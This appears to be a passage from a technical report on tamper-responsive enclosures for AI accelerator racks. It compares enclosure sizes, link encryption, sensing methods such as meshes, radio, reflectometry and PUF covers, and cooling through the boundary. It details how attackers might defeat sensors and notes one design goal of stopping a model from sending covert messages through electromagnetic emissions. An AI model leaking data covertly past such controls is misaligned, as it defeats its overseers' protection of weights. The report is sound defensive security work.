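*Anti-tamper System* (Sion, 2018), a patent application filed for Private Machines, describes an internal interface that can be the only connection between the security electronics and the computer they protect. The computer can then change without altering the system's security properties. An enclosure maker might use this approach to protect Nvidia, AMD and Google accelerators with the same security electronics. The metalwork would be harder to reuse, since the R1 already needs four versions of its inner box for four families of motherboard.

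### The same 72 accelerators, enclosed three ways

Suppose the goal is to protect the 72 accelerators in one Vera Rubin rack, which holds four in each of its 18 trays. Enclosing each accelerator separately would require a redesigned board, because Nvidia mounts two on each superchip. The count below assumes that each enclosure has one opening for power, two for coolant (in and out), one for the links between accelerators, and one for all other data. A rack enclosure needs no opening for the accelerator links, because they stay inside it.

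| | Singly | In trays of four | As one rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosures | 72 | 18 | 1 |
| Openings per enclosure | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Total openings | 360 | 90 | 4 |
| Total monitored area | 6.8 m² | 14.7 m² | 8.8 m² |
| Accelerators exposed per breach | 1 | 4 | 72 |
| Breaches needed to get 1,000 accelerators | 1,000 | 250 | 14 |

The openings differ greatly in size. One network opening on the rack has to admit the cables for all 72 accelerators, and the rack's coolant pipes carry almost all of its heat. Individual enclosures could do without pipes if their cold plates stayed outside, reducing their total from 360 openings to 216.

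Trays need the most monitored area because they are flat boxes that also hold CPUs and network cards. The GPUs in this rack also communicate through nine separate switch trays, so putting four GPUs in one enclosure does not keep the traffic among them inside it. Some switches do calculations on the data passing through them, which requires decrypting it, and Petrie and Aarne would give such switches the same protection as accelerators. If all nine switch trays need enclosures, with four openings each, the tray design grows to 27 enclosures and 126 openings, and the single-accelerator design grows to 81 enclosures and 396 openings.

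Eight-GPU servers are easier to divide among enclosures because their switches are in the same chassis as the GPUs, so the links between a server's GPUs would never cross the enclosure boundary. Supermicro's *Secure AI* describes a server with eight linked Blackwell Ultra GPUs. At eight per server, 72 accelerators would need nine enclosures with four openings each, or 36 openings in total, and each breach would expose eight accelerators.

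A larger enclosure does not by itself raise the share of accelerators that an attacker can expect to capture. If a method works nine times in ten and each failure disables everything inside, the attacker keeps about 90 percent of the fleet on average, whatever the enclosure size. But larger enclosures leave the attacker fewer to open, and they increase the damage from one lucky success. To keep the total labour equal, a rack enclosure would have to take about 70 times as much work to open as a single-accelerator enclosure.

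### What encrypted links change

An attacker who taps an unencrypted link outside the boundary can copy model weights or insert false data without touching the enclosure. Every link that crosses the boundary therefore needs encryption, plus authentication so that the receiver can detect altered messages.

The amount of data to encrypt falls sharply as the boundary grows. Each Rubin GPU exchanges 3 terabytes per second with the others in its rack (3.6 by VentureBeat's figure), and this traffic crosses both a single-accelerator boundary and a tray boundary. Only the external network traffic, at 0.45 terabytes per second for each GPU, crosses a rack boundary. For a whole cluster serving users, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens (pieces of text) per second would send out only about 40 gigabytes per second,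 which is 1/75 of what a single Rubin GPU exchanges with the others in its rack. A training run spread over several rooms would send much more data between the rooms.

Petrie and Aarne make a rough estimate of the cost of encryption for an H100. A common method, AES-256 with authentication, takes about 75 operations per byte. The H100's links to other GPUs carry 900 gigabytes per second, so encrypting them would take

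900 × 10⁹ × 75 ≈ 6.8 × 10¹³ operations per second,

or about 3 percent of the chip's capacity. The connection towards the wider network would take about 0.5 percent. Encrypting all traffic between the processor and its high-bandwidth memory would take 11 percent, which is a good reason to keep that memory inside even the smallest boundary. Dedicated circuits might lower these costs. Where they cannot keep up, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a pseudo-random sample of the traffic, which is much cheaper but does not keep it secret.

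Third parties can build an enclosure around someone else's accelerator, but they can't easily add encryption to its internal links. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want early purchase contracts to cover link encryption as well as tamper protection. Until recently, designers had to enclose the links as well as the chips. NVIDIA offers a protected mode for eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers that covers all eight GPUs and four switches but leaves the links between them unencrypted for speed, so an enclosure has to hold all twelve chips and the wiring between them. The Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts its GPU links, so a designer can now consider enclosing trays or single accelerators without changing the chip.

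The guarantee processors also need to know which accelerators are talking to each other. Petrie and Aarne propose a procedure for setting up an encrypted group:

1. The operator declares which accelerators may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its approved receivers, either in a local table or through an outside body that can refuse permission.
3. It creates a random session key for its outgoing data, encrypts that key separately for each receiver, and sends it to them.
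4. The receivers recover the session key and use it to decrypt the data.

Accelerators in separate enclosures can then work as one group, and the rules can limit the group's size. But the guarantee processor has to control the encryption keys, and Nvidia's built-in encryption does not automatically give it that control. A guarantee processor on the network card would not receive the traffic between GPUs in the same rack, and one placed on those links could not decrypt the traffic without the keys.

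Because accelerators share keys, a breach can also expose messages sent from outside the opened enclosure. In this procedure, each sender uses one session key for all its receivers, so an attacker who extracts the keys from one accelerator can read what its partners send under those keys and forge messages from them. In a rack where all 72 accelerators exchange data, this affects messages from the other 71. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a private key that they never share, which would expose forgeries but would not stop the eavesdropping. For protection against theft, the "1" in the table is therefore too optimistic unless the compromised accelerator's partners quickly replace their keys.

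### A small enclosure inside a large one

A specifier can also put one enclosure inside another. Petrie and Aarne recommend considering a larger enclosure around a chip-scale one, because it makes it harder to bring tools to the chip. For example, a focused ion beam machine works on a sample in a vacuum chamber, so an attacker has to get the chip out of its rack before using one.

The ENFORCER already does this on a small scale. Its membrane surrounds the computer and the microcontroller, and the microcontroller chip has its own shield that triggers erasure if someone penetrates it. An intruder who got through the membrane would still have to defeat the chip's shield to reach the keys.

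Thiergart and colleagues apply the principle to buildings. For machines that handle the most sensitive models, their draft requires shielded racks inside a shielded facility. The racks must weaken electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, so that nobody can reconstruct secrets from the emissions and a model can't use them to send covert messages. This shielding does not detect intruders, but an operator who already has to buy closed metal cabinets could add tamper sensors to them at less extra cost.

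The two boundaries can respond to tampering differently. A sensible arrangement for AI racks would be a tamper-evident cabinet with tamper-responsive enclosures around the accelerators or trays inside. Technicians could open the cabinet under supervision to reach pumps and power supplies, and a false alarm in one inner enclosure would not disable all 72 accelerators. An attacker who cut through the cabinet would still have to get through each inner enclosure separately.

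But that attacker might carry the trays to a laboratory and work on them without hurry. To prevent this, the inner enclosures could erase their keys if they lose contact with the cabinet, but then a loose cable or a saboteur could trigger the erasure. The designer also has to avoid giving both layers the same weakness. If both use the same mesh and monitoring circuit, a method that defeats the cabinet may also defeat the enclosures inside it.

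## Sensing an intrusion with meshes, potting, switches, radio and PUFs

Nearly every tamper sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the resistance of a track or the strength of a radio signal, compares it with a stored reference, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches smaller intrusions, but heat, vibration and ageing can also trigger the alarm. Engineers developed most of these sensors for hand-sized modules. A tray has about 0.8 m² of surface to monitor and a rack about 9 m², and some methods scale to these areas much more easily than others.

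### Lid switches

A lid switch is an electrical contact that a closed cover holds in one position. Lifting the cover opens or closes the contact, and a circuit then erases the keys. According to *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021), Amazon's key-management HSM, which is certified at Level 3, has such a switch under the removable cover of its hard metal case. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019) describes HP's Atalla module, which used pressure instead. Two tightly fastened covers press on its circuit board, and prying them apart releases the pressure and opens several connections.

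A switch does not detect an entry that leaves the lid in place, such as a hole drilled through the side wall. Switches are still worth fitting to a tray or rack, because a contact tolerates heat well and costs about as much on a large door as on a small lid. Contacts could also go under the mounting of each cold plate to detect its removal. The chip's own circuits cannot easily do this, because a heat sink usually has no electrical connection to its chip.

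### Resistive meshes and the smallest hole they detect

A circuit can monitor a mesh's resistance by passing a small current through each track. A cut greatly raises the resistance, and a short between neighbouring tracks usually lowers it. Thales' *Mesh Sensor*, a ready-made circuit block for chip designers, has 16 inputs, each with a low and a high alarm threshold. Thales gives a detection time of under 100 microseconds and an operating range of −40 to 125°C, measured at the chip.

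The width and spacing of the tracks set the smallest hole that the mesh is certain to detect. A drill reliably breaks a track only if its hole is wide enough to span a full track wherever the drill lands. If tracks of width *w* alternate with gaps of the same width, a hole of diameter 3*w* always spans at least one whole track, but a smaller one may only nick the tracks on either side of a gap. If a second layer of tracks covers the gaps in the first, a diameter of 2*w* is enough.

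Immler and colleagues use these rules to compare designs. A payment-industry requirement specifies about 0.15 mm for track width and separation, which corresponds to a 0.3 mm hole in a mesh without gaps. Gore's envelope for IBM's modules has about the same limit. It has four layers of winding tracks, and the layout varies between devices so that an attacker cannot learn it by opening another one. HP's Atalla module had tracks and gaps of 1 mm, so by the same rule a hole would have to be about 3 mm wide to be certain to break a track. One version of that module nevertheless passed at FIPS 140-2 Level 4. The only apparent difference from the Level 3 version was that it also erased its keys when the temperature left a set range, so a buyer cannot infer a fine mesh from a Level 4 certificate.

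*Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, jaseg's survey of about 30 devices, found that most used coarse meshes, with features of 0.5 mm or larger, made with ordinary processes for rigid or flexible circuit boards. Screen printing, which manufacturers use for keyboard membranes, can produce features as fine as those in most of these meshes, or finer.

After making a hole in the mesh, an attacker still has to reach something useful through it, and thin tools are short. Immler and colleagues estimate that a 0.3 mm drill works to a depth of about 4.5 mm at best, so a few millimetres of material between the mesh and the chips increase the size of the smallest useful hole. A tray or rack with spare room can gain some security this way without a finer mesh.

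Meshes are difficult to scale up because larger enclosures need more track, and a manufacturing flaw anywhere along the track can ruin the panel it is on. With tracks and gaps of 0.1 mm, each square metre of mesh contains 5 kilometres of track per layer. A 10 × 10 cm panel needs 50 metres per layer, a tray 4 kilometres and a rack about 45 kilometres.

Small changes are also harder to detect in a long track. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can't Touch This*, consider an attacker who short-circuits a 5 × 5 mm patch of a 10 × 10 cm mesh. The resistance changes by about 0.25 percent, which a good circuit can measure if the temperature is steady. If a single track covered a whole rack, shorting the same patch would change its resistance by only about 3 parts per million. Copper's resistance changes by roughly 0.4 percent per degree, so warming by a thousandth of a degree would have a larger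 effect.

A large mesh therefore has to be divided into many separately monitored sections. With sections of 10 × 10 cm, a tray would need about 80 and a rack nearly 900. Five sixteen-input monitors like Thales' could cover the tray, and 55 could cover the rack. This is affordable, but each section needs its own connections inside the boundary, and the panels need to overlap at the joints so that nobody can slip a tool between them.

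Even a well-divided resistive mesh can miss a hole too small for its tracks to detect, or a careful repair that restores the original resistance. It also does nothing against someone measuring radio emissions from outside.

### Measuring capacitance instead

A capacitive mesh measures the electrical coupling between neighbouring conductors. A circuit applies a changing voltage to one conductor and measures the small current this causes in another. Cutting, moving or replacing a conductor changes that current. A nearby foreign object can also change it without touching anything, whereas a resistive mesh registers only changes to its own tracks.

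Immler and colleagues also consider capacitance harder to imitate, because the differences they measure are only a few femtofarads (millionths of a billionth of a farad). This sensitivity makes the sensor react to harmless objects, so they shield the mesh with grounded copper layers on both sides. Removing part of this shield also disturbs the measurement.

A capacitive monitor needs a more complicated circuit than a resistive one. A resistive monitor can compare each track with two limits, while a capacitive monitor has to measure many pairs of conductors precisely and correct for temperature. It can still miss holes too small to affect its conductors much, and repairs that bring the measurements close enough to their original values.

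### How potting protects a mesh

Potting is a barrier that hides the mesh and makes it hard to remove in one piece, but it does not sense an intrusion itself. The manufacturer wraps the electronics in the mesh, pours liquid resin around it and lets the resin harden. If the resin bonds to the tracks more strongly than the tracks hold together, pulling or scraping the resin away breaks the tracks, and the monitoring circuit detects the damage. The strength of the bond therefore matters as much as the hardness of the resin. The potting of IBM's module is opaque and resists both tools and solvents, according to Immler and colleagues.

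An attacker can dig through resin alone for as long as they like, because nothing reacts. With a live mesh inside the resin, one slip can be enough to trip the enclosure. The combination still does not protect against attacks that need no contact, and a weak bond would let someone expose the mesh's tracks intact.

Götte and Scheuermann say the usual construction is about a centimetre thick, including several millimetres of potting resin. A 5 mm layer of resin would take about 4 litres around a tray and about 44 litres, or roughly 50 kg, around a rack. The weight is manageable, but resin blocks heat and would seal every door and replaceable part it covered. It seems better suited to small areas such as the monitoring circuit, the key store and the edges of mesh panels. Götte and Scheuermann also describe a proposal by Kreft and Adi to use the resin itself as a sensor. Small radio transceivers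 around a chip would measure the pattern of reflective grains mixed into the resin, and digging through it would change the readings.

### Temperature, voltage, light and radiation

Some attacks change the conditions in which a chip operates instead of breaking its housing. HSMs use separate sensors for these:

- A temperature sensor trips the enclosure outside a permitted range, mainly to stop attackers from chilling the memory.
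- A voltage sensor reacts when the supply goes too high or too low, but can miss a glitch shorter than its reaction time.
- A light sensor inside a dark housing detects an opening that lets light in, but can miss a tiny hole or one in a shaded place.
- A radiation sensor detects X-rays or other ionising radiation that could disturb the memory holding the keys.

These sensors do not detect an intruder who works under normal conditions, so they can supplement a mesh but not replace it. They are cheap enough to install throughout a rack, but the normal range is harder to define there. Immler and colleagues give an operating range of only 10 to 35°C for the IBM 4765, a successor to the 4758. The coolant entering an AI rack can be at 45°C, and temperatures inside change with the workload. A designer would have to set separate limits for sensors near the cold plates and sensors near the walls.

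Ordinary handling can trigger the other sensors too. Indicator lights would have to be outside the monitored space or the light sensor's view. The SL5 draft recommends periodic X-ray inspection, which might trigger a false alarm from a radiation sensor unless inspectors had an authenticated way to announce it.

### Echoes in an ordinary circuit board

Time domain reflectometry gets more information from a mesh than its total resistance. A circuit sends a sharp voltage pulse into a track. Part of the pulse is reflected wherever the track's electrical properties change, and the circuit records the pattern of echoes as the mesh's fingerprint. A cut or an attached wire adds an echo, and the echo's delay shows roughly how far along the track the change is.

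*High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) presents such a circuit, built from standard parts costing less than €10. Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) describes the design, in which a common microcontroller generates the pulse and measures the echoes, using a very precise timer and two fast converters that turn voltages into numbers. A chip normally used to boost HDMI video signals gives the pulse its sharp edge. Classifier software compares each measurement with the stored fingerprint, and the circuit erases the data only when enough successive measurements show a significant change. Waiting for several measurements filters out brief disturbances but delays the response.

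The prototype's time resolution and pulse rise time are both under 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), a 25-fold improvement over earlier work. A signal in a typical circuit board travels about 15 cm per nanosecond, and an echo has to go out and back, so 200 picoseconds correspond to roughly 1.5 cm of track.

The mesh can be an ordinary printed circuit board. The repository for *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring* contains designs for four-layer test boards with four meshes each, and mentions about 120 specimens. The classifier detected every attack that Götte and Scheuermann tried, including touching a track with an oscilloscope probe and soldering tiny connections to it. Hackaday adds that the circuit could distinguish copies of the same mesh, so an attacker could not simply substitute an identical board.

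Hackaday reports that the circuit also picks up temperature changes. This is a concern for AI hardware because a mesh next to a busy accelerator would warm and cool with every job. Catching every attack on a laboratory bench does not show how often a hot tray would trigger a false alarm. A designer could store fingerprints for several temperatures, but would have to check that an intrusion could not be mistaken for a warm mesh. The method would also miss tools that barely change the tracks' electrical behaviour, although Hackaday thinks an attack on this system would require great skill and some custom equipment.

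Flat circuit boards suit the sides of a tray. A pulse weakens and spreads as it travels, so a large surface would still need many short meshes. If each 10 × 10 cm section had its own circuit, the measuring parts would cost up to €800 for a tray and about €8,800 for a rack. Sections could share a circuit through switches, but checks would then be slower. No one appears to have built a reflectometry mesh at that size, but the parts are ordinary and cost little compared with the accelerators.

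The same technique can monitor cables. *Active Time Domain Reflectometry for Tamper Indication in Unattended Safeguards Systems* describes how Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, working with the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared a flexible, high-quality instrument with a cheap commercial version for authenticating data from unattended nuclear monitoring equipment. In an AI rack, a similar sensor might detect a tap on a copper cable between two enclosures, though the link would still need encryption.

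### A rotating mesh

In their earlier paper, Götte and Scheuermann tried to make a coarse mesh secure by spinning it around stationary electronics. An attacker has to work on a moving target or stop it first. The spinning part carries an accelerometer, which measures the outward acceleration

*a* = *ω*²*r*,

where *ω* is the angular speed and *r* the sensor's distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and a distance of 10 cm, this is more than 100 times the acceleration of gravity. Halving the speed cuts the reading to a quarter, which even an ordinary sensor registers easily. Earthquakes are no problem by comparison, because even severe ground shaking seldom goes far beyond the acceleration of gravity itself, about a hundredth of the sensor's normal reading.

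A small drone motor drove the prototype, which used circuit boards as its mesh. It ran at more than 1,000 revolutions per minute when clamped to a workbench, and the accelerometer readings closely matched the theory after correction. It vibrated at high speed and had room for only one or two Raspberry Pis, which are credit-card-sized single-board computers.

A rotating mesh has two advantages for hot electronics. It only has to sweep over each point once per turn, so it can have gaps that let cooling air through. It also needs no potting, so a technician can stop it, take it apart and repair the contents. But the mesh moves slowly near its axis, and the shaft needs extra protection there.

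A spinning mesh is a poor fit for an AI rack. A cylinder around a cabinet 1.1 m deep and 0.6 m wide would have to be at least 1.25 m across. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, its rim would travel at about 240 km/h and experience 700 times the acceleration of gravity. Even at 380 revolutions per minute, enough for 100 times gravity at the rim, it would move at 90 km/h beside people working in the aisle. The coolant pipes and power for 227 kilowatts would also have to enter near the axis. Spinning a mesh around the long axis of a single tray would be gentler but would take up the height of about ten trays. The method is more plausible for a small, separate computer that holds the site's keys.

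### Radio waves inside a server case

Staat and colleagues monitor the space inside a metal case instead of its surface. One antenna sends radio waves, which bounce off the walls and components, and a second receives the result. Opening the case or inserting a metal object changes the paths of the waves. The sensor compares the received strength at many frequencies with a reference from when the case was known to be intact. For each frequency, it calculates

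*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²),

where *a* is the current strength and *b* the reference. The value is 0 if the two are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. A signal at half its reference strength gives 0.2. The sensor averages *d* over all frequencies and trips if the average exceeds a threshold.

Staat and colleagues simulated attacks repeatably by having a robot lower needles through pre-drilled holes. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm deep. They then tested it in a running Dell server measuring 45 × 76 × 9 cm, with working fans and a processor that alternated between idle and full load about every three hours. Over ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm.

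Fans and heat made detection harder because turning on the fans changed the signal abruptly and the readings rose and fell with the processor load. Staat and colleagues therefore recorded 300 normal measurements beforehand and dropped the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold set so that no normal measurement counted as an attack, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes. Two radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

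These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Staat and colleagues left out 53 of the 170 holes through which a needle could enter the server, and most of those 53 were in a region that the antennas covered poorly. They also set the threshold with the normal measurements from the same experiment. Zero false alarms in ten days on one server is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the rate in a large fleet. The processor temperature varied by more than 20°C, but the test did not include the cold, humidity and shocks of shipping.

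The method is attractive for large enclosures because a few antennas can cover a complicated space without a fragile mesh. An operator can fit them to existing hardware and record a new reference after a repair. The method is less suited to a tray, which is only 4.5 cm high, half the height of the test server. Sensitivity is poor within about a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall, and below about 3.3 gigahertz, every point in the tray is that close to its top or bottom. Higher frequencies would help, and Staat and colleagues also suggest trying them for finer detection.

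Liquid cooling might remove much of the fan noise, but flexible hoses and bubbles in the coolant could introduce other changes. The experiments used only metal needles, so they do not show how well the system detects tools that barely affect radio waves. The prototype was also slow. Each complete reading averaged ten measurements, which together took about 2.5 seconds with the laboratory instrument and 7 seconds with the cheap chips. Staat and colleagues did not optimise it for speed, but a sensor that must erase keys during a break-in would have to be much faster.

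### Adding a programmable reflector

In a follow-up study, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) put a programmable reflector inside a desktop computer case of 43 × 43 × 20.5 cm. The reflector is a circuit board with 64 small elements, each of which can reflect radio waves in one of two ways, so software can change the paths the waves take. In the tests, a robot inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions.

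The reflector helped most when a fan was running. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues first chose the threshold with the fan off. With random reflector settings, the system missed 24 percent of insertions and gave no false alarms. When they turned the fan on, 83 percent of normal measurements exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold eliminated the false alarms, but the system then missed 77 percent of insertions. They then used software to search for the reflector setting at which the fan disturbed the signal least. With that setting and the original threshold, the system gave false alarms on 2.4 percent of normal measurements and missed 20 percent of insertions. With a newly chosen threshold, it gave no false alarms in the test and missed 22.8 percent of insertions.

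A false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent per measurement is far too high for an enclosure that erases keys at the first alarm. At four measurements per second, the enclosure would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would help only if the disturbances were independent, and fan vibrations may not be.

Most of these misses come from using a very narrow frequency band. The original system used 7 gigahertz of bandwidth, which can conflict with radio regulations. In the desktop case, the full band missed no insertions, while a single 20-megahertz band with a fixed reflector setting missed 77 percent. The reflector can recover part of the loss.

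The enclosure can also make forgery harder by keeping its reflector settings secret and varying them. An attacker who knows how an intrusion would change the signal might try to hide the change by transmitting a false signal, but without the settings the attacker does not know what to transmit. In these tests, a bandwidth of 320 megahertz was enough to keep the share of undetected insertions under such an attack below 10 percent. The study did not combine this protection with the optimised fan setting in one system, and none of the tests used an AI server.

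### Covers that contain the key

Immler and colleagues used a capacitive mesh as a PUF, so the cover supplies the key. Their prototype covers one side of a 14 × 14 cm circuit board. It is a flexible printed circuit 0.243 mm thick, with 16 driven conductors on one layer and 16 receiving conductors on another. The conductors cross in 256 regions, each with about 1,800 overlaps. Small random differences in the copper give each cover its own set of capacitances.

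The key goes through four stages:

1. At the factory, a circuit inside the enclosure measures the cover, derives a key and encrypts the device's secrets with it. It stores correction data to compensate for small measurement errors later, and discards the key.
2. While the device is off, only the encrypted secrets and the correction data remain in memory.
3. At start-up, the circuit checks the cover for cuts and shorts, measures the capacitances again, and reconstructs the key if the cover has not changed too much.
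4. While the device runs, the same mesh acts as a live sensor. An alarm erases the decrypted secrets from memory.

The measurement compares neighbouring regions to cancel variations that affect the whole cover, and gives 128 values. Across 115 covers, the values had a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads, while the noise in one measurement was 1.7 femtofarads. Averaging ten measurements reduced the noise enough to extract about 665 bits of randomness per cover under ideal conditions. Using coarser steps to allow for changes in the environment lowers this to about 535 bits. The useful amount is smaller still because neighbouring values are partly related, but a common cryptographic key needs only 128 or 256 bits.

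Immler and colleagues tested the protection by turning off the check for broken conductors and drilling into several covers. They estimate that one 0.3 mm hole changes at least 23 of the 128 values. This removes at least 80 bits of the key material, by a cautious measure that assumes the attacker guesses the most likely values first. An attacker who knew all the remaining values would still need an impractical number of guesses.

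Repairing a hole reduced the number of values that differed. After a 5 mm hole was repaired under conditions much easier than a real attacker would have, 18 values still differed, or about 62 bits. After a 0.3 mm hole was repaired, only 8 did, which Immler and colleagues consider few enough to guess if an attacker could also obtain the other measurements. A separate check of each region's total capacitance still exposed both intrusions. X-ray images showed the layout of the conductors but nothing useful about the key. Immler and colleagues aim for security comparable to FIPS 140-2 Level 3 and do not claim protection against every attack.

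The main benefit is that the enclosure can be stored or shipped without a battery. While the enclosure is off, it holds no readable key to erase, and damage to the cover destroys the means of recovering the key. *FORTRESS*, a later project, also presents batteryless envelopes as a way to avoid the limited battery life of actively monitored ones.

The benefit ends when the device starts, because the working secrets are then in memory in readable form. From then on, the cover needs a live alarm and fast erasure like any other mesh. An AI accelerator that runs almost continuously is in this state nearly all the time. Reading the key is also slow for a tamper alarm. Measuring the whole cover once takes 38 milliseconds, and the tenfold averaging for start-up takes 384 milliseconds, before any further processing. That delay is harmless at start-up, but the live sensor would have to react much faster.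 Thales, by comparison, gives under 100 microseconds for its resistive monitor.

Covering a tray would take about 41 panels of the prototype's size, and a rack about 450. The prototype's measuring circuit uses 0.6 watts, so the circuits for a rack would use about 270 watts, or about 0.1 percent of the rack's total power. Wiring, correction for uneven heating and joints between panels would be harder problems. Staat and colleagues think such covers are promising but not easy to extend to whole systems.

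Radio could in principle provide a PUF for a larger space. At the 35th Chaos Communication Congress, the talk *Enclosure-PUF* demonstrated how the radio behaviour inside an enclosure can protect secrets without a circuit to detect an attack or delete data. The speakers presented the method as suitable for ordinary computers and easy to retrofit. The radio reading must change after an intrusion, but the key derived from it must also contain enough unpredictable information and be the same at every start-up, despite fans, heat and ageing. Staat and colleagues describe finding and analysing that source of randomness as non-trivial.

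Losing the key does not by itself stop an accelerator, so a PUF meant to enforce promises about future use would also need either a mechanism to disable the accelerator or a chip that cannot start without the key.

### Batteries for sensors that cannot switch off

A conventional tamper-responsive enclosure must monitor for intrusion continuously from the factory to the end of its life, including weeks in a warehouse or on a ship. If its battery runs out, the keys are lost and nobody can be sure that the housing remained intact. HP's Atalla system had two batteries on the carrier board and eight more on an expansion card. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically ship such modules by priority service in insulated boxes with gel packs to prevent false alarms.

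Power use depends on the sensor. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that the electronics on their rotating mesh drain about 1.7 ampere-hours per year, close to the capacity of one small lithium cell. A tray with 80 sections could run on a modest battery if the sections shared a few efficient monitors. The motor for the rotating mesh needs far more power, an estimated 10 watts, so a 100 watt-hour laptop battery would run it for ten hours. Capacitive covers that monitored a whole tray continuously would use about 25 watts and empty the same battery in four hours.

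Radio sensing also needs a battery, since Staat and colleagues say that any loss of power must count as a loss of integrity. In a data centre, the building's backup supply could power the sensors, with a smaller battery inside the boundary for outages and transport. The internal battery has to last until staff can restore power, or an ordinary electrical failure could make every enclosure in the building lose its keys. A PUF avoids this problem for stored secrets, but only if the enclosure does not have to respond by disabling hardware while it has no power.

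### Combining sensors for a tray

No single method covers a tray well. A practical design could line the walls with ordinary circuit-board meshes and read them by reflectometry. Switches would protect the doors and cold-plate mountings, and potting would protect the monitoring circuit and mesh joints. Temperature and voltage sensors would guard against attacks that manipulate those conditions. Radio sensing, which would be unlikely to share the mesh's weaknesses, could cover the space inside once tests in liquid-cooled trays had shown that its false alarms were rare enough.

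Measuring the impedance of the power wiring offers another independent check. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues mention work on programmable chips in which changes in this impedance revealed added resistors or a polished chip package. Such measurements might detect changes close to the chip that a wall mesh had missed.

The table compares the methods for use around AI accelerators.

| Method | Area | Heat tolerance | Battery need | Maturity |
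|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid switches | Any size, but only doors and covers | High | Small, for a response while unplugged | Commercial |
| Resistive mesh | Card-sized modules; many sections for a tray or rack | Monitor rated to 125°C, but the IBM 4765 only to 35°C | Yes, low power | Commercial |
| Capacitive mesh | Small modules; many channels for larger areas | Needs correction for temperature | Yes, unless used as a PUF | Commercial in simpler forms |
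| Potting | Small modules or selected parts of a tray | Traps heat | None by itself | Commercial |
| Temperature, voltage, light and radiation sensors | Any size, with sensors at several points | Good, but limits must fit the tray | Yes, low power | Commercial |
| Time domain reflectometry | Circuit-board test meshes; many sections for a tray | Reacts to temperature; untested in a hot tray | Yes | Working prototype |
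| Rotating mesh | One or two very small computers | Good, because air can pass through | About 10 W for the motor | Working prototype; impractical for a rack |
| Radio | A whole server, with blind spots | Worked with processor swings above 20°C | Yes | Ten-day laboratory test |
| Radio with programmable reflector | A desktop computer case | Fan tested; long-term heat not tested | Yes | Laboratory experiment |
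| PUF cover | 14 × 14 cm; about 41 panels for a tray | Designed for −20 to 60°C | None while off; live power while running | Prototype with 115 covers |

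## Getting the heat out through a closed boundary

A small HSM can shed its heat through the resin that seals it. Suppose 5 mm of plain resin surrounds a box of 20 × 15 × 5 cm, about the size needed for one accelerator board. If the electronics draw 25 watts and their heat spreads evenly over the box, the inner face of the resin runs about 7°C hotter than the outer face. At 1,200 watts the difference would exceed 300°C, and the chip would fail long before it got that hot. An accelerator needs a better way to shed heat, and most of the options make the boundary thinner or less complete.

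### How much a thin layer heats the chip

The thermal resistance of a flat layer is the temperature difference across it for each watt that flows through:

*R* = *t* / (*kA*),

where *t* is the thickness, *A* the area and *k* the material's thermal conductivity, in watts per metre per kelvin (W/mK). A difference of one kelvin (K) is the same as a difference of one degree Celsius.

Suppose the 1,200 watts that Petrie and Aarne assumed for one chip cross a sensing layer 0.1 mm thick over 16 cm², roughly the area of the two large silicon dies in a Rubin GPU. If the layer conducts 0.3 W/mK, its resistance is

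0.0001 / (0.3 × 0.0016) ≈ 0.21 K per watt,

so it makes the chip about 250 K hotter. At 5 W/mK it adds about 15 K. At Rubin's reported 2,300 watts, the two figures rise to 480 K and 29 K.

Ordinary mesh materials conduct heat even less well than the 0.3 W/mK case. *Tamper-proof electronic packages with two-phase dielectric fluid* (Campbell, David and colleagues, 2018), an IBM patent, lists polyurethane resin, thin films of the plastics Kapton and PVDF, and tracks of copper, nickel-phosphorus or carbon ink. Plain polyurethane and PVDF typically conduct about 0.2 W/mK, and standard Kapton about 0.12. A Kapton film 0.025 mm thick would add about 160 K at 1,200 watts. Copper conducts about 400 W/mK, but copper tracks help little because the heat still has to cross the plastic that carries them. Manufacturers can raise a resin or soft pad to between 1 and 5 W/mK, and sometimes higher, by mixing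 in ceramic powder. The 5 W/mK case is therefore realistic for a special thermal pad but not for a standard security mesh.

The chip has little thermal margin. Silicon processors generally have to stay below about 100°C, and coolant that enters a Rubin system at 45°C leaves at about 55°C, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. This allows a temperature difference of about 50 K between the transistors and the liquid, and the existing package and cold plate already use part of it.

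An operator can compensate with colder coolant, but this raises cooling costs. NVIDIA cites industry estimates that each degree of chiller temperature changes cooling energy costs by about 4 percent, so offsetting an enclosure that adds 5 K would raise them by roughly 20 percent. A site that cools its liquid with outdoor air could also have to run chillers.

### A sensing layer under the cold plate

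When the boundary runs between the chip and its cold plate, heat flows from the chip through the sensing layer into the cold plate outside. No coolant enters the protected space, so the cooling needs no openings, and pumps and hoses can leak or fail without wetting anything inside.

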